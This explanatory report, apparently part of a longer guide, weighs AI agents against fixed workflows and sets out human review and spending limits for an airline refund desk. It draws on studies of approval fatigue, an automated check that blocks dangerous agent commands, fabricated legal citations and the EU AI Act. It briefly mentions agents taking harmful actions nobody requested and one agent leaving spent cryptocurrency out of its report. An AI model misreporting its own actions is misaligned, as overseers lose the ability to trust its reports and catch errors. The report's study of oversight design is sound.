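Agents do much better than single-pass systems when nobody can plan the steps in advance. OpenAI's *BrowseComp* (2025) has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. A question might describe a research paper through several vague facts about its writers and ask for the title. Each question's creator checked that a few simple searches would not find the answer.

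In OpenAI's tests at launch, GPT-4o correctly answered 0.6% of the questions without web access and 1.9% with it. OpenAI's Deep Research agent, which can search for many minutes and change direction as it learns more, correctly answered 51.5%. In July 2025, OpenAI reported 68.9% for its newer ChatGPT agent. People who tried the questions gave up on about 70% of them after two hours.

Web access alone made little difference, so most of the gain came from a model that could search persistently and use what it found. OpenAI had also trained Deep Research on similar tasks, which gave it an advantage. Because the creators left out questions that an ordinary search could answer, the scores don't show that an agent would do better on a typical question about a fare rule.

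Code repair looked less favourable to agents at first. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used a fixed procedure, in which the model never chose its next step, to repair real bugs in public software projects. The model narrowed the bug's location from files to functions to lines, then wrote several possible repairs. Software tested these and chose one. The procedure fixed 96 of 300 bugs (32%) at an average cost of $0.70 per bug, which was better than the open-source agents of the time.

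Coding agents have since done much better than that result. Developers now train models to work in this kind of loop, and a repair often depends on information from the last failed test. However, the newer agents also use much stronger models than *Agentless* did, so the improvement doesn't measure the benefit of the agent design alone. The bugs are also public, so newer models may have seen some of the repairs in training.

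An agent can check its progress in both long searches and code repair. It can test a repair or compare a candidate paper with the clues, then discard attempts that fail. Pass@k matters when an agent can do this. A refund agent seldom gets feedback that shows whether its attempt was wrong.

### Choosing by type of task

The evidence favours a fixed workflow for a claim that depends on one booking and one written rule. The airline already knows the steps, and an agent would cost more and might skip the lookup. Agentic retrieval may be worth the extra cost for a question that draws on many documents, such as how the airline's rules differ between countries, because it gives fuller answers. Somebody then has to check the claims that the documents don't support. An agent is better for work where each step depends on the result of the last one, especially if software can test the outcome.

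These recommendations rest on only a few studies, most of which used different models and tasks, so the airline should run its own comparison. Both designs should use the same model, documents and past claims, and the agent's payment tool should record payments without making them. Running each of 200 claims eight times takes 1,600 runs per design. The airline can then compare average success, pass^8, cost and the largest overpayment, and report ordinary and unusual claims separately.

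The designs should also be compared at equal cost. If the agent costs three times as much per claim, the airline could run the cheaper system three times and take the majority verdict. A system that is right 90% of the time on every claim would then be right 97.2% of the time, provided its errors are independent. For the system that is always right on half the claims and right 80% of the time on the rest, voting raises the average only to 94.8%, and it can't correct claims that the system always gets wrong.

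If the agent does better than the fixed workflow only on unusual claims, such as those for tickets that combine two airlines, the airline can send it just those claims and leave the rest to the workflow. Code can recognise such tickets from the booking.

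## Placing human review and limits

Whichever design handles a claim, the airline will probably want a clerk to approve some of the results before they take effect. This protects passengers only if the clerk notices when a result is wrong. The banks that received SCHUFA's scores were free to disagree with them but hardly ever did. Experiments on people who read a model's answers or approve an agent's actions suggest that such deference is common.

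### People who ask a chatbot for medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether language models help people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home.

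When the models received the whole scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

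The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with users, compared with 95% when they worked alone, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then named a relevant condition in their final answers only about half as often as the models had mentioned one. They had little help in choosing, since the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only 34% of the suggestions were right. In one extreme case, two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

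The participants were pretending to be ill, and the models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions. The participants also had no medical training to check the advice against, so they were more like a passenger using the airline's chatbot than a refund clerk, who knows the fare rules. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a language model playing each participant. The simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. An airline that tests its chatbot on simulated passengers should therefore also watch some real passengers use it.

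### When a person and a system do better together

A clerk who knows the subject might be expected to improve on the system she supervises. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for this effect in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, the AI system alone and the two together. To compare results on different scales, they used Hedges' g:

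g = (average of the combination − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

The effect size g also includes a small correction for sample size. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a randomly chosen score from the combination is higher than one from the comparison about 67% of the time when g is 0.64, and about 44% of the time when g is −0.23.

| Combination compared with | g |
|---|---|
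| People alone | 0.64 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better alone | 0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The last two rows show much of the reason. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In another experiment with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule it.

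In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the clerk does. Adding an explanation or a confidence level made no significant difference on average, so an airline shouldn't expect either to make its review work. Dividing the task in advance, so that the AI does only the parts it is better at, looks more promising, but only three of the experiments tried it, and their average gain was not statistically significant.

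Results varied greatly between experiments, and probably few used models like today's. The comparison is also demanding, because nobody knows whether the person or the system is better until both have been tested. An airline can test both by giving the same past claims to its clerks and its system separately. If the system is more accurate on simple claims and the clerks are more accurate on tickets that combine two airlines, the clerks' time is better spent on those tickets. There can still be reasons to keep a person on simple claims, such as giving a passenger someone who can listen to her objection.

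### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have a stronger reason than most people to check a model's answers, because a court can punish them for filing false ones. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions about such made-up material, with the tool used, the kind of error and the penalty.

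The list held 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that blogs about legal AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025, so the list tripled in less than ten months. In Britain, a barrister's separate count reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

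The growth in court cases involving AI hallucinations may have passed its peak. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and describes the problem as accelerating. But Keckley's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters. Both can be true if the first quarter was unusually high. The number could have fallen because people are checking more, models are hallucinating less, or judges have stopped writing about the problem.

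These cases are weaker evidence about professional review than they first appear. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most involve people representing themselves, and many of those people have no easy way to check a citation. The list also includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers checked properly, so it can't give a rate at which review fails. It does show that a duty to check and a risk of punishment are not always enough, even when checking means searching for a case name.

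As with the legal research tools, searching for the case name doesn't catch every error. Legal Reader cites an analysis of 3,609 errors that classed 53% as invented cases, 26% as real cases wrongly described and 20% as false quotations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions new court rules that require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. A refund desk could similarly require the clerk to open the cited fare rule before she can approve a claim.

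### Programmers approving an agent's commands

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, as read-only by default and requiring the user's approval before it edits a file or runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

Most of the requests are probably harmless, as the company says, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test how closely people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved.

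Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. An automatic check, in which a model reviews each tool call and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped 6 that the check allowed. The testers and the check therefore both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

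| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than the check alone. The testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the check also blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. So a second reviewer may be least useful where the first one fails, and an airline that assumes their mistakes are independent could overestimate the benefit of using both.

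Testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit explains that drop, but not why they missed five in six at the start.

Anthropic published these results to justify a product change, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. From 14 August, the automatic check replaced manual approval as the default for new sessions on several of its plans, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that it later became the built-in starting mode on every plan. The testers were working on somebody else's code in an artificial environment, and they might have been more careful with their own projects.

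A more serious gap is that the comparison has no figure for harmless commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, cites earlier company figures for real use, in which the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of the ones it should have blocked. The evaluation used tasks that deliberately left unclear how far the user's permission extended, and found a significantly higher miss rate than the company's. Such tasks are harder than ordinary ones, so this result isn't an estimate for everyday use, but it suggests that the 89% depends on the commands being clearly dangerous.

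Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automatic check. But users chose between the two modes themselves and may have used them for different work, and a model graded the harm.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), an independent programmer who writes about the security of agents, accepts that people can't usefully approve an action every few steps. He points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about deliberate attacks. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic says the check does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes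 changes to live systems.

The experiment is good evidence that frequent approval requests are a weak safeguard, but much weaker evidence that an airline should replace its clerks with a second model. A clerk can compare a booking with a fare rule more easily than a tester can judge a line of code, and nobody has measured how many wrong refunds an automatic check of this kind would catch.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, but only 3% of its individual requests. They will reject some plans as a matter of taste, so the 39% isn't a rate of errors caught, but people evidently engage more with a plan than with a single command. Similarly, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and only 20% of those on how to do it.

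### Supervision by experienced users

People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers the period when manual approval was the default. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop, and they interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

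Anthropic interprets this as a change of method: experienced users stop approving each action and instead step in when something needs correcting. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, agrees that it isn't recklessness. The Decoder, a news site, stresses that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled with experience, but only to about one turn in eleven.

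Users' reasons for interrupting the agent slightly weaken Anthropic's interpretation. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Users also stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Stopping a harmful action is not among the common reasons listed, though some corrections may have prevented harm. The study also compares users at different stages, and people who distrusted the agent may have left before reaching 750 sessions.

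A separate sample of nearly a million tool calls, made by customers' own systems, gives an idea of how many actions would need approval. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, but the true share is probably lower, because Claude classified the calls and often reported human involvement where there was none. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version.

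A refund desk would have a much higher share of irreversible actions. If it handles 400 claims a day with fifteen calls each, it makes 6,000 calls. Every claim ends with a message to a passenger, so at least 400 of those calls are irreversible, plus the payments, compared with 48 at a rate of 0.8%. Reviewing only the irreversible calls would require far fewer than 6,000 approvals, but still too many for one clerk to read closely.

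Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but its later experiment supports the conclusion. The conclusion covers routine steps and doesn't imply that a clerk's approval of a large payment is useless. The February study didn't test whether such approvals help.

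### Limits in systems that companies use

Companies that run agents seem to rely at least as much on restricting them as on watching them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. They analysed 86 survey responses about systems in use or on trial. Among the 60 systems for which respondents said how many steps ran before a person intervened, 68% ran about ten or fewer, and 47% ran fewer than five.

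In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent worked within a structured workflow. One agent that helps doctors get insurance approval always looks up the coverage, reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. It chooses its own steps only within each stage. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with strict tests. Fourteen of the 20 teams did no fine-tuning, mainly because it takes a lot of effort and they would have to repeat it when the model changed.

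The teams used several methods to limit the damage an agent could do. One agent that investigates software faults can read the live system and write a report, but an engineer makes any changes. Others work in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the real environment, and software checks their results before they reach the real one. Another agent gets only the access rights of the employee using it. Where a second model graded the answers, the teams sent low-confidence ones to experts and also checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample matters because agents' stated confidence was a poor guide to which tasks they had failed in the airline tests.

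These percentages don't describe agents in general. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks, most interview teams were in the Americas, and survey respondents could skip any question. They caution against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They also studied systems that had reached use or trial, with no comparison group of abandoned projects, so they can't establish that the limits were the reason these systems got that far.

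Agents have gained more freedom since the fieldwork, at least in programming. In Anthropic's data for October 2025 to April 2026, each user message set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. The switch to an automatic check in August removed many of the remaining approvals. No survey as broad covers late 2026, so it's unclear whether agents in banks, hospitals or airlines now have the same freedom.

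### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. The oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

The people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things:

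- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For most uses of remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by features such as the face, at least two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

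These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review). Deciding airline refunds is not a listed use, so the refund desk would probably fall outside Article 14 even after they take effect.

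Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum share of errors for reviewers to catch. An organisation could train its staff, warn them about automation bias and install a stop button, and its reviewers could still miss most errors. The evidence from Claude Code is a good reason to also measure what share of errors reviewers catch.

### Setting limits for the refund desk

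The airline can introduce its agent with very little freedom and extend it as the results justify.

1. **Give it read-only access.** The agent looks up bookings and fare rules and recommends a verdict. It needs no open internet connection, and it should see only the passengers whose claims it is handling.
2. **Let it write drafts.** The agent prepares the payment and the reply, and a clerk sends them. The airline records every change the clerk makes, because these changes show where the drafts go wrong.
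3. **Cap the spending in code.** There should be a limit for each booking, so that several small payments can't add up to a large one, and another for each day.
4. **Make actions reversible.** Payments can wait in a queue until the next morning, when a clerk can still cancel them. A refusal can include a link that reopens the case with a person.
5. **Put approval points at the few steps with serious consequences.** These might be payments above 300 euros, changes to a booking, and refusals where the airline moved the flight by more than three hours.
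6. **Audit a random sample of everything else.** The sample has to include refusals as well as payments.

The daily cap and the time between checks determine how much the airline can lose before anyone notices. Suppose the desk normally pays out 36,000 euros a day and sets the cap at 45,000. If a clerk compares the previous day's total with the usual figure every morning, a fault can cost at most 45,000 euros before she sees it. If she checks only once every five working days, it can cost 225,000.

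At an approval point, the clerk should see the booking number, both departure times, the fare rule and the amount. Code should copy these from the airline's records, because a summary written by the agent can leave out important details. OpenAI's agent, for example, left the test cryptocurrency it had spent out of its report.

The value of the review depends on how many errors the clerk catches. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 payments and 50 are wrong.

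| Review | Errors caught | Wrong payments sent |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk reads all 1,000 and catches 13.6% of errors | 7 | 43 |
| Clerk reads all 1,000 and catches 80% | 40 | 10 |
| Clerk reads a random 200 and catches 80% | 8 | 42 |
| Clerk reads 200 that code has flagged, containing 35 of the errors, and catches 80% | 28 | 22 |

The 13.6% comes from testers who approved programming commands and may be far from the rate for clerks who check refunds. The 80% and the 35 flagged errors are invented for the example. With these numbers, a clerk who carefully reads a random fifth of the payments catches slightly more errors than one who approves all of them by habit. Selecting the payments well helps much more, and code could do this by flagging large amounts, tickets with two airlines, and passengers with more than one booking.

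Shortening the list won't be enough to make clerks read carefully, since the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The airline therefore needs to measure how many errors its own clerks catch. It can occasionally add claims with known errors to the queue, tell the clerks that it does this, and have the software block those payments whatever the clerks decide. If a clerk catches 40 of 50 planted errors, her catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. If she catches only 10, the airline should change the screen or the way it selects claims for review before blaming her.

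Audits also need to cover enough cases. If a clerk checks 60 randomly chosen payments and finds no errors, the airline can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such payments are wrong. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 payments without an error, as in the tests for rare faults after fine-tuning. These figures assume that the clerk recognises every error, so the audit should be slower and more thorough than the daily approvals, and preferably done by someone who hasn't seen the agent's verdict.

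If the audits stay clean for several months, the airline can raise the 300-euro limit or remove an approval point. It should restore the tighter limits whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the fare rules, and keep them until audits have covered the changed system.
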